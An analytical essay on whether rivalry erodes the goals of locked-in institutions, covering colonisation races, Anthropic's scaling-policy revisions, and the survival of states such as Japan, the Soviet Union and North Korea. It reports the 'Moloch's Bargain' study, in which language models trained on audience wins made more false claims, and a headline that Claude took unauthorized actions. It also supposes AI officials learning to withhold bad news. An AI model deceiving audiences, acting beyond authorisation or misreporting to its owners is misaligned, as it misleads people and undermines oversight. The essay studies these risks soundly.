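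The waste can be enormous. Hanson calculates that if seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light-year, a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. So colonists would spend up to a million times as much on each tougher seed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks behind.

Shulman accepts that the civilization with resource-intensive goals would also burn resources to expand faster, as long as this increased what it could eventually use for happy lives. But each newly occupied region leaves less to race for. Near the end of the race, burning a star to save a few days would gain almost nothing, so that civilization would stop and keep its remaining resources. Pure expanders might keep burning theirs until the end.

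In a later chapter on the frontier, Hanson comes closer to this view. He still expects colonists at the leading edge to spend almost nothing on luxuries. Far behind the edge, though, colonists could set aside a tiny fraction of their resources for people who stay put. This would slow the colonists very little, so selection against it would be weak. The people who stayed could fill the abandoned oases around them, so their rather arbitrary preferences would determine how most of the region looked for a long time.

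Hanson also allows that a strong central government could prevent the race by keeping all colonists' goals nearly the same. It would have to act before a variety of colonists got too far away for it to punish them. Hanson claims only at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

Hanson and Shulman disagree less about who would win than about how much would be left. If an institution can easily copy its instructions and keep them unchanged, Shulman's argument seems stronger. In Hanson's account, competition eliminates other goals because they slow colonists down, but storing a few lines of instructions would hardly slow an institution. Even so, an institution that keeps up with its competitors could find that the race has burned much of what it hoped to use.

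A difference in speed also matters less than a difference in exponential growth rate. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a wave of colonists moving at 79% of another's speed covers about half as much space, and that fraction doesn't shrink over time. But if the faster wave surrounds the slower one or takes all the good oases first, the slower one gets much less.

### When there is nothing left to claim

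Shulman's small delay is harmless only because colonists can reach a limited region of space. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, leaving only those within some billions of light-years. In unlimited space, a delay of one part in a trillion would eventually be ruinous. After a trillion trillion light-years, the slower civilization would be a trillion light-years behind, and faster probes would have surrounded it long before then.

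The same reasoning applies to economic growth. Suppose two institutions start at the same size and grow until the faster one has multiplied its size by some fixed amount and runs out of room. The table shows the slower one's final share of the total.

| Slower one's growth rate | Room for thousandfold growth | Room for millionfold growth | Room for trillionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% below the rival's | 48% | 47% | 43% |
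| 5% below the rival's | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% below the rival's | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

The handicap in the first row means growing at 2.97% a year while the rival grows at 3%. The number of years doesn't matter, because faster growth also uses up the room sooner. Small handicaps are survivable even with room for a trillionfold expansion, but one as large as Haven's is not. A contest for Earth would have far less room for growth than one for the galaxies, unless growth came from better technology instead of more land and energy.

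Finite resources don't stop every kind of selection, however. The market selection theorem assumes bounded resources, and the losers still end up with nothing, even though every investor in the model receives some income in every period. This can happen only if they have promised that income to someone else, through loans or bets.

An institution could protect itself from this by refusing to sell its future income. Blume and Easley describe a case from the economist Scott Condie in which an investor who dislikes unknown odds has a safe income and doesn't trade. The investor survives indefinitely but has no effect on prices. An institution with its own land and energy might similarly keep its share forever, but it would give up whatever it could have gained from borrowing and insurance.

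### If others can take it afterwards

All of this assumes that institutions keep what they have claimed. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis takes few resources to defend, so conquering it takes more resources than it is worth. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis, but they wouldn't let the attacker use its resources.

If that is wrong, an institution that plans to compete first and spend on its goals later may never get to spend on them. Suppose two institutions have divided everything equally. One starts spending 20% of its income on its goals and the rest on weapons, while the other spends all its income on weapons. The second then has a military advantage of 1.25 to 1.

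If a successful attack takes much more than a 1.25 to 1 advantage, the border holds and the first institution can go on spending. If that advantage is enough, the attacker might take a tenth of the first institution's territory. The attacker would then have 55% of the world's income and an advantage of about 1.5 to 1, so its next conquest would be easier, and each one after that easier still.

The first institution could prevent this by spending everything on weapons too, but it would have to do so for as long as its rival was a threat. It would keep its half of the universe and its original goals, but never get to act on those goals.

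## Whether rivalry changes the goals of AI systems and their developers

Rivals can change an institution without defeating or outgrowing it if they give it a reason to change its goals. AI systems learn from whatever their owners reward, so a system that learns from customers may pick up habits nobody intended. Competitive pressure may also lead the owners to abandon a principle if they think keeping it will only help their rivals.

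### Training language models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models, which are AI systems that write text, become less honest when they learn from winning. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Training had three steps:

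1. The model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or story, and reasoned about each before writing it.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played twenty people with different backgrounds. Each of them commented on the messages and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model further on the message that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning behind it.

In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, which could help it learn what parts of a message had worked. Both versions combine selection with inheritance, because the model's messages become more like the ones that won.

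El and Zou then tested the trained models against the originals on new material and used GPT-4o to check for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows the results for models that also learned from comments. The last two columns give the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | False or misleading claims | Other harmful content |
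|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The other harmful content was populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts. Nine of the ten measures got worse, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Training without the comments produced the same pattern.

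El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training, and the 14% is a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6%. For elections, it pairs a gain in votes for Llama with a rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen.

False claims can explain very little of Llama's success in sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. If GPT-4o caught most of the misleading pitches, a company that filtered them out would probably have kept nearly all of the gain. In elections, avoiding populist statements could forfeit more of the gain, because Qwen's populist statements increased by about as much as its win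 rate did. On social media, Llama won more often while making fewer false claims.

Qwen's sales barely improved after training, but it still became more misleading. Competition may therefore make models less honest even when it doesn't make them more successful. Or any further training may weaken a model's existing habits, including honesty, whatever data is used. El and Zou mainly compared trained models with untrained ones, so their results don't separate these explanations. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help distinguish them.

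Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%) in a test with Llama. Participants only had to say which description made them more likely to buy, and like the simulated audience, they saw only the messages. Deception should do well under these conditions because nobody can catch it, whereas a customer who received a plastic watch case might not come back.

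After fairly light training, the models' behavior shifted in a direction nobody had asked for, though this doesn't show that they acquired new final goals. An institution that let its AI staff learn from customers would have to check each lesson against its principles before passing it on. It could do this and stay competitive if honest messages do almost as well, as they seem to have done in sales.

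### A promise to pause

AI developers are more like the institutions that might one day be locked in, because they have stated principles, serious rivals, and leaders who must choose when competition conflicts with those principles. The clearest record of such choices comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

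According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But readers could easily think it had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

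Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), adding an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it has made some commitments to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

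Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark PC Gamer repeated.

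Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise before keeping it had made the company fall behind its competitors. This fits well with Bostrom's suggestion that powers may cut back on costly activities once they foresee losing.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky advocated for the changes and considers the earlier approach of specific commitments a mistake. Karnofsky had earlier identified competition between societies as the force most likely to keep breaking up stable institutions.

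Later revisions were smaller. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate, and said this had also been true in February. This freedom is much weaker than a promise to pause, because rivals, customers and staff can't hold the company to it.

Anthropic gave competition from rivals as its reason for weakening the pledge, but pressure from investors and the government may have mattered too. According to The Next Web, in the same few months that Anthropic weakened the pledge, it filed to sell shares to the public and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk during a dispute.

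### Slowing down in 2026

Rivalry does not always weaken commitments, since Anthropic did not grow steadily less cautious after February. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and let them return only after meeting certain security criteria. OpenAI also slowed some of its work, though neither company stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

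That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI models should improve more slowly, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

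Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January so it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

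The delay gives the world less time than it seems to, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and most of the progress still happens. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

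Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company continues it as AI research accelerates. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These estimates measure what the world gains but not what Anthropic gives up. Losing six full weeks of progress would halve a three-month lead, but a company may lose far less if its researchers keep working on everything except pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, the problem Adler had raised.

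In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models remained before people lost control of AI, and nothing useful happened during any of the waits, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei suggests that the law should require waits of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic hasn't offered to adopt waits that long on its own. Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

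Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's call to slow down came from the company that was winning the race. A company in the lead can probably be more cautious than one trying to catch up, so the delay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if it were behind. It does suggest that rivalry limits a company's caution rather than eliminating it.

### Why a careful developer might keep going

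Another commenter on the same post summarized the case against stopping alone. Suppose a developer thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds it quickly itself, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If the developer stops and nobody follows, it has lowered the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, by its own estimate.

The conclusion changes if stopping might persuade others to slow down. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping then gives the developer better odds than continuing if it is more than 57% likely to cause that slowdown. People who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about whether Anthropic should stop, because they expect different responses from its rivals. Lifland thinks developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious,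 and resume slowly if negotiations fail.

A bigger problem with the argument is that every developer can use it. If three companies each sincerely believe that they are the careful one, all three will keep going, and at least two of them are wrong. An outsider who watched only their behavior could hardly tell them from three companies that didn't care about safety.

Conditional commitments are sensible because they let each developer promise to slow down without risking being the only one that does. But they have no effect until developers can check on each other, because no developer is obliged to be cautious if it can't confirm that its rivals are.

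### Did Anthropic change its goals?

Whether rivalry changed Anthropic's goals depends on what its promise to pause was for. In Anthropic's account, pausing was a way to reduce the risk to the world, and the company stopped promising it when it came to expect that pausing alone could increase that risk. If so, Anthropic changed its methods but kept its goals, as Japan's government may have done when it took up guns again. Someone who valued the promise for its own sake would say that Anthropic gave up a principle. The published policies don't show which view is right, and Anthropic's leaders might disagree about it.

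A value-stable institution could have made the same revision if its final goal was to keep the overall risk low, and AI staff might have made it sooner than people did. But if the founders had made the pause itself a final goal, the institution would have had to pause however much progress its rivals made, and it would have lost influence because of its values.

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years, and the original promise lasted about two years and five months. This is good evidence that people under competitive pressure reconsider burdensome commitments. But it can't show whether an institution designed to prevent such reconsideration would do the same, or whether that institution would survive.

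### Competition before lock-in

Rivalry may therefore influence goals mostly before they are locked in. Developers who are still competing can drop principles that slow them down, and lock-in then preserves only what is left. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of permanently giving up a principle that slows it down. The principle has an 81% chance of surviving two years of competition, but only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

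Founders could try to avoid this by competing first and restoring their principles afterwards, much as Shulman's colonists postpone building happy lives. But the colonists' probes carry fixed instructions, whereas a company has to rely on people who have spent years explaining why those principles were impractical, and who may have hired others who agree.

Competition can also spread good principles. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". One way it works, he says, is that he asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

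Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but the mechanism is plausible. It should work best for practices that attract staff or customers without slowing a company much, such as publishing a safety framework rather than stopping work for a year. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top.

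A founder might also lock in a conditional goal, such as keeping a rule for as long as the main rivals keep it. The institution could then abandon the rule without any change in its values, so it would never be bound by a rule that a ruthless competitor ignored. Rivals would also have some reason to keep the rule, because breaking it would free the institution to do the same. But the founder would have to accept that the worst-behaved rival could end the rule for everyone.

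Competition may affect a locked-in institution through its AI systems. Developers will probably build these systems from models that have already spent years learning from customers and voters. If those models have picked up the behaviors that El and Zou measured, and nobody notices before the founders make the systems permanent, error correction will preserve those behaviors just as it preserves the institution's principles.

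## How rivals have ended or changed states, and what AI alters

No court or police force protects states from one another, so their history is probably the best test of what outside competition does to an institution that resists change. Rivals have conquered some states and frightened others into reform, but a few states have survived for decades while their neighbors grew far richer. Most of this pressure worked through soldiers, officials and workers, who could lose heart, change sides or leave, and an AI-run institution might have hardly any of these people.

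### Why rivalry might select among states

The best-known theory of how competition changes states is in the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no higher authority to turn to, so each has to look after itself. Other states notice when those that do this badly lose land, wealth or independence. Waltz thought that states disappear much less often than firms do, so most of the change comes from states copying each other. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the book, states end up more alike in how they behave than in their culture, type of government or history. That is roughly what we would expect if states copied each other's methods and kept their own goals. For example, many armies copied the Prussian general staff without adopting anything else from Prussia.

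The sociologist Charles Tilly put more weight on war. By his count, Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Wars kept getting more expensive, so rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies to pay for them. Rulers who couldn't raise enough money and men lost their territory to those who could.

Hendrik Spruyt, another political scientist, thinks war explains less than this. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) describes how territorial states such as France, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League in northern Europe all tried to profit from the growth of trade in the late Middle Ages. By about 1650 the leagues and city-states had declined markedly. Territorial states were better at making everyone contribute, lowering the cost of doing business, and holding their subjects to agreements.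 The Hanseatic League, for example, had trouble making every member town keep the treaties it signed.

In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt rejects the claim that territorial states won because they were bigger and better at fighting. A reader's notes on the book at adambrown.info give two other reasons for their success. States preferred to deal with organizations like themselves, which helped city-states, because they had recognized borders, and hurt city leagues, which had none. The Hanseatic League also tried to copy more successful forms, and at one point planned to become a tighter association with its own government.

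If Spruyt is right, a well-armed institution can still lose because others won't treat it as a proper member of their system. The towns of the Hanseatic League mostly wanted to trade, and some of the larger ones survived as city-states after it broke up. An institution whose final goal was to remain a league could not have achieved that goal by splitting into city-states.

### How often states die

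Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, examined how often states die and why. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, 50 of the 202 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2003 died, most of them violently. Half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's description of Fazal's later book, *State Death*. That share is higher because many of the 202 states are young.

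Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Poland disappeared this way in the eighteenth century. Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival.

If weak states survive about as well as strong ones, goals that weaken a state may not make competition much more likely to eliminate it. And if location determines which states survive, selection doesn't favor any particular goals. In the Price equation, the covariance between goals and survival would be close to zero.

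Fazal also found that conquest and occupation virtually stopped killing states after 1945. Researchers disagree about why:

- Fazal emphasizes changing norms, meaning that governments came to regard conquest as illegitimate. Mark Zacher has similarly written about a norm of territorial integrity.
- Stephen Brooks has argued that conquest pays less now that companies spread production over many countries. Peter Liberman disagrees that modern economies are poor prizes, because a ruthless conqueror can extract a lot from an industrial society.
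- Nuclear weapons and American alliances may have made conquest too dangerous, whatever anyone thought of its legitimacy or profits.

These changes came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Fazal and Griffiths (2014), in *Membership Has Its Privileges*, combine security, economic and normative changes to explain why having one's own state became more attractive after 1945. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that the norm doesn't stop every state.

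AI's likely effect on conquest depends on which explanation is right. If conquest stopped because it was unprofitable, automation could make it profitable again, since captured robots and power stations could run without workers who might strike. However, a defender might be able to wipe the machines' software first. If conquest stopped mainly because of norms, a rival that cares only about growth would have little reason to respect them.

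The peaceful period is also very short compared with the time spans that lock-in involves. Suppose an average of 150 states had existed for 80 years, or 12,000 state-years, without a conquest. The true risk of conquest could still be 1 in 4,000 per state per year. At that rate, a state would have an even chance of lasting about 2,800 years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

Assadi gives another reason not to rely on recent history. Technology has changed so quickly that selection hasn't had time to spread the best institutions for one level of technology before the next level arrives. If progress eventually slows or stops, selection could have enough time to spread them.

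State death is also a poor measure of whether a state's goals survive. Japan in 1868 and Russia in 1991 both kept an independent foreign policy, but their governments fell and the new ones pursued different goals.

### Japan and the American fleet

The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 and largely closed it to foreigners. The only Europeans they allowed to trade were the Dutch, at Nagasaki. This policy lasted more than two centuries because no country strong enough to challenge it was interested in doing so. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into the bay below the capital and demanded that Japan open its ports.

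The shogun's government could not fight the ships, so it signed a treaty in 1854 and a broader trade treaty in 1858. Many samurai found the terms humiliating and wanted to expel the foreigners. Two domains with their own armies, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought them. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a fleet from four countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns a year later.

Both domains responded by buying Western weapons, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate. Some of the people who had most wanted to expel the foreigners did the most to adopt their methods. The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's special place as the country's warriors.

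No foreign power conquered Japan, but the foreign threat brought down its rulers because armed competitors at home could exploit their failure. If the final goal was independence, Japan succeeded, though it changed almost everything else to do so. A samurai who valued the old order for its own sake lost nearly everything in about twenty years.

An AI-run shogunate would have faced the same warships and needed modern weapons just as badly, but it could have started building them without persuading a hereditary class to give up its privileges. If it had also controlled all the weapons in the country, no domain like Satsuma could have overthrown it. Military threats would still force such an institution to change its methods, but they would be much less likely to replace its leaders or principles.

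### Why the Soviet Union ended

The Soviet Union ended without a foreign invasion. The economist Bryan Caplan argues, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that it ended because its elite stopped believing in it. The regime limited contact with foreigners, but news leaked in, and senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people in other countries were richer and happier.

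Caplan's main evidence is the timing. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began. In Econlib's *The Idea Trap*, he argues that if failed policies had been enough to destroy the leaders' faith, the Soviet Union would have ended seventy years earlier.

Loss of faith mattered most when power changed hands. Nikita Khrushchev admitted some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralized loyal Communists. The colleagues who later removed him stopped discussion of those crimes, but as they grew old, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided this by considering only hard-liners.

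The Soviet collapse also has economic and military explanations. Soviet growth slowed sharply after the mid-1970s, and a fall in oil prices in 1986 cut export earnings. Western estimates commonly put military spending at around 15% of output or higher, over twice the American share, and the army spent nine years fighting in Afghanistan. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan compared the Soviet collapse with the survival of Kim Jong Il's regime. A commenter replied that killing a couple of million more people wouldn't have made the Soviet Union any wealthier.

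I think these explanations fit together better than either side allows.

Until the mid-1970s the Soviet economy was slowly catching up with the richest capitalist countries, so an official who visited the West in 1960 could come home believing that his country would overtake it. By 1985 the economy was still growing, but too slowly to sustain that belief. Officials could therefore have lost faith because of the economy even though it was nowhere near collapse. But poor growth alone doesn't bring down a police state, since North Korea has survived much worse. This all rests on very little evidence, and Caplan concedes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically a single observation.

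Caplan draws a general dilemma from it. A totalitarian state can protect its future leaders from foreign ideas by cutting itself off, but then it can't borrow technology and falls behind. If it stays open enough to keep up, its future leaders see how other people live. Ordinary dictatorships have a milder version of the problem because many of them provide reasonable prosperity. China after Mao kept its one-party rule, but it gave up much of what Mao had wanted.

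The dilemma depends on what the rivals are like. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states share the world, so officials who look abroad see only more poverty. Each state needs to keep up only with two others that are almost as stagnant. Caplan adds that having more independent countries makes it more likely that one will liberalize and make the rest look bad.

### How North Korea has survived

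North Korea chose isolation. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North produces less than 2% as much as the South, which has about twice as many people. The South's defense budget is larger than the North's whole economy. At least several hundred thousand North Koreans died during the famine of the 1990s, but the government stayed in power.

North Korea has lasted more than three quarters of a century, although Caplan expects a hermit state's neighbors to overwhelm it in the long run. Its artillery can hit Seoul, and it has had nuclear weapons since 2006. China sent an army to save it in 1950 and now accounts for most of its trade. North Korea is also a buffer between China and an American ally. Fazal found that position very dangerous for states, but it has probably helped North Korea, because China would rather pay for the country's survival than have American troops on the border.

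The regime has also managed to pass power from father to son twice. A commenter on Caplan's 2005 Econlib post pointed out that the children of a dynasty's founder tend to be less formidable than the founder. Copies of an AI system would not be less formidable than the original.

North Korea has succeeded at surviving but has nearly failed at having influence. It has less than 2% of the peninsula's economy, although its weapons bring it more attention than its wealth would. The government has also shown some flexibility, tolerating private markets after the famine because its own distribution system could no longer feed people.

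North Korea shows that an institution can fall very far behind without being conquered. But its survival also depended on a powerful ally and on neighbors with a lot to lose, which loyal staff alone can't give an institution.

### Conquest, trade and emigration

Conquest would still work against an AI-run institution, since missiles can destroy the data centers it runs on. But wars often end before the losing army has been destroyed, because soldiers surrender, desert or mutiny, as much of the Russian army did in 1917. Loyal AI soldiers would keep fighting until they were ordered to stop or had nothing left to fight with. An attacker would have to destroy more of what it hoped to capture, or find a flaw that let it take over many identical systems at once.

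AI officials might also give better warnings. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan attributes such mistakes partly to subordinates' fear of delivering bad news. An AI system has no family to protect, but it may still learn to leave out bad news if its owners reward it for sounding loyal.

Cutting off trade and technology could hurt an AI-run institution more than it hurt earlier states, because the institution needs advanced chips that very few countries can make. It could assign millions of AI researchers to replace what it can no longer import, but if it has a tenth of the world's computing power, the rest of the world can run nine times as many. Isolation would put it in roughly the same position as the hermit states, but its rivals would advance faster than theirs did.

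AI changes the reason for isolation. The Soviet Union couldn't send engineers and diplomats abroad without showing them how foreigners lived. An institution could have AI systems read every foreign journal and extract the useful designs, then reset those systems to an earlier state. It would get the technology without keeping any converts to foreign ideas, which removes most of Caplan's dilemma as long as the useful knowledge doesn't itself undermine the institution's principles.

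AI would remove most of the pressure that emigration puts on a state. Nearly three million people left East Germany between its foundation in 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. Many were young and skilled, so the state was losing the workers it most needed. If machines do the work, a state loses little when people leave, and its government might even welcome having fewer people to feed. Emigration would hurt it only if its goals required a population, or if it still relied on a few human experts. The closest equivalent for AI staff is theft, but a thief would take a copy and the original would keep working for the state.

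### Officials who can't lose faith

Loss of faith among officials is the channel that depends most on human nature. In 2008 Caplan expected a future dictatorship to deal with it by scanning officials' brains, testing their genes or extending the leader's life. He thought better surveillance of the public would do little, because the real danger was secret skeptics inside the party. Replacing the party with loyal AI systems like those Finnveden and colleagues describe would be a more direct solution.

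This wouldn't help if a person still had the final say. Gorbachev needed the cooperation of a large and reluctant bureaucracy. Thousands of AI officials loyal to the general secretary would have carried out his reforms promptly, so automation could have made the Soviet Union easier to change from the top. To prevent this, the officials would have to be loyal to the institution's principles and refuse orders from a leader who had abandoned those principles. Few rulers would want staff like that, so the stability of many AI-run states may still depend on the person in charge.

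### Aid to rebels

During the Cold War, the superpowers armed each other's enemies. Fearon (2017) shows that the number of civil wars rose steadily through that period to 48 in 1992, then fell to around 30. Local grievances caused many of these wars, so the count doesn't measure foreign aid, but foreign money and weapons kept some going for years.

Rebels usually need part of the army to stand aside. Soldiers ordered to shoot at a crowd sometimes refuse because the people in it are like their own families. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the January 2026 uprising in Iran, in which millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The AI cameras the government had installed to enforce its dress code did not prevent the uprising. The government survived by using live ammunition and bringing in foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have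 exceeded thirty thousand.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use Iran to show the limits of AI surveillance. The case supports their point but is less reassuring about AI soldiers. Foreign militias have few ties to protesters, and armed robots would have none. A government with enough armed robots could put down an uprising, so it wouldn't need surveillance good enough to prevent one.

An outside power could send rebels drones instead of rifles, so that a small group could fight without recruiting thousands of people. It could also try to corrupt the state's AI systems. This would resemble bribing a general, except that an attack that worked on one copy of a system might work on every copy.

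### Does repression slow innovation?

If repression held back technology, a repressive institution would fall behind its rivals, and they would eventually end or change it through the older channels. There is good reason to expect repression to have this effect, since inventors have less to gain when the ruler can seize their companies. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found an important exception in China's facial recognition industry.

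Beraja and colleagues combined records of local unrest, police purchases of facial recognition AI, and software releases by Chinese firms. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Unrest and purchases might have had a common cause, so they also looked at unrest caused by chance differences in the weather, and found a somewhat larger effect.

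To see whether the technology worked, the study compared how places responded to weather that usually encourages protest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather on protest by about a quarter. The reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other government departments had no clear effect, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run local governments. The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain, and in some versions of the analysis it is only narrowly statistically significant.

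Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is an early, modest version of a state replacing the people who enforce its rules.

The firms also benefited. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, they had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other AI firms didn't seem to suffer.

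Repression therefore doesn't have to slow every kind of innovation. But facial recognition is the technology most likely to benefit, because the police pay for it and supply the data, so a state could lead the world in facial recognition and still lag in medicine. The new products were mostly small improvements. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI, or its success in AI mainly to repression.

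Later research has found that repression can limit how useful AI is for authoritarian control. Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people under repression hide what they think, which leaves less useful information for training AI. An earlier abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that in an experiment with Chinese censorship data, AI censors became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased. Governments can add posts from freer countries to the training data, but this helps only in part because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, political discussion in China often sounds very different from discussion on Western platforms.

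Free rivals may therefore be useful to a repressive state. Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* observes that data from democracies provides valuable information for repressive AI elsewhere. Trade can also spread the finished tools. Soviet leaders had reason to fear what came in through trade, but some governments now import technology that helps them stay in power. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

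Anastasopoulos and Lian describe another limit, which arises because real opponents are rare. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are planning a revolt. It will flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The police then have to ignore most of the alarms or harass thousands of harmless citizens. Anastasopoulos and Lian think more computing power can't solve this.

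They are right about a single scan, but the problem is smaller if AI analysts can investigate each alarm with little effort. The table shows what happens if each further check is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently.

| Number of checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 |

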